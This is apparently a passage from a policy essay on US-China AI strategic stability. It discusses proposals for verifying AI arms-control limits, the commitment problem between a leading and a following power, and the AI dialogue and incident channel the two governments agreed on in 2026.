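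Verifiable limits on AI would rely less on goodwill. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems look alike and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal valuable secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to use distinct hardware or other visible markers. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is more hopeful about inspections in his contribution. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could ask its owner to account for how it had been used. They would aim to reduce "dark compute", meaning computing power with no known use, to an acceptable level.

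Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting AI systems inspect a data centre and report only whether it complies with the rules. This could protect secrets, but both governments would first have to trust the inspecting system. Brundage points out that earlier arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation, a delay that matters if one side expects its position to get worse every few months.

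Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty limiting its advantage, since only the follower would gain from it. He is probably right if the leader feels safe. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to change the leader's mind, because a treaty would then protect its data centres as well as its rival's security. Their case for negotiation therefore depends on a threat that critics find hard to believe.

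A leader could also give assurances about how it would use its power, but the record since 1999 gives little reason to trust them. Western governments recognised Kosovo's independence less than nine years after affirming Yugoslavia's territorial integrity. NATO bombed Libya little more than seven years after Libya agreed to disarm, and the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after reaching it. China is far better able to punish a broken promise than any of those countries was. But if AI eventually took that ability away, China would lose it just when it most needed the promise.

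If the United States deliberately left American data centres open to attack, its assurances to China might be more believable, since China could punish it for breaking them. Mueller acknowledges that this conflicts with protecting the data centres. Private companies own most of them and would be unlikely to welcome the idea.

Some researchers would therefore rely less on promises. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine mutual restraint and assurance with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. A follower could similarly make its nuclear forces harder to destroy. It would then have more reason to expect that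 it could protect its interests later, without having to trust the leader.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They also committed to "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by the term.

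When President Xi visited Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. However, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese government's English text called it AI, even though both leaders had accepted the White House's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

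An incident channel could prevent a war that would otherwise begin with a misunderstanding. If an important American training run failed, for example, officials could ask Beijing about it before assuming sabotage. The channel would do much less about the commitment problem, because a follower that correctly expects to become weaker already understands its situation. The passages that ChinaTechNews quotes set no limits on chips, training or weapons.

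Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words when the two conflict. If he is right, Beijing will judge American intentions more by chip controls than by what American officials say in the dialogue.
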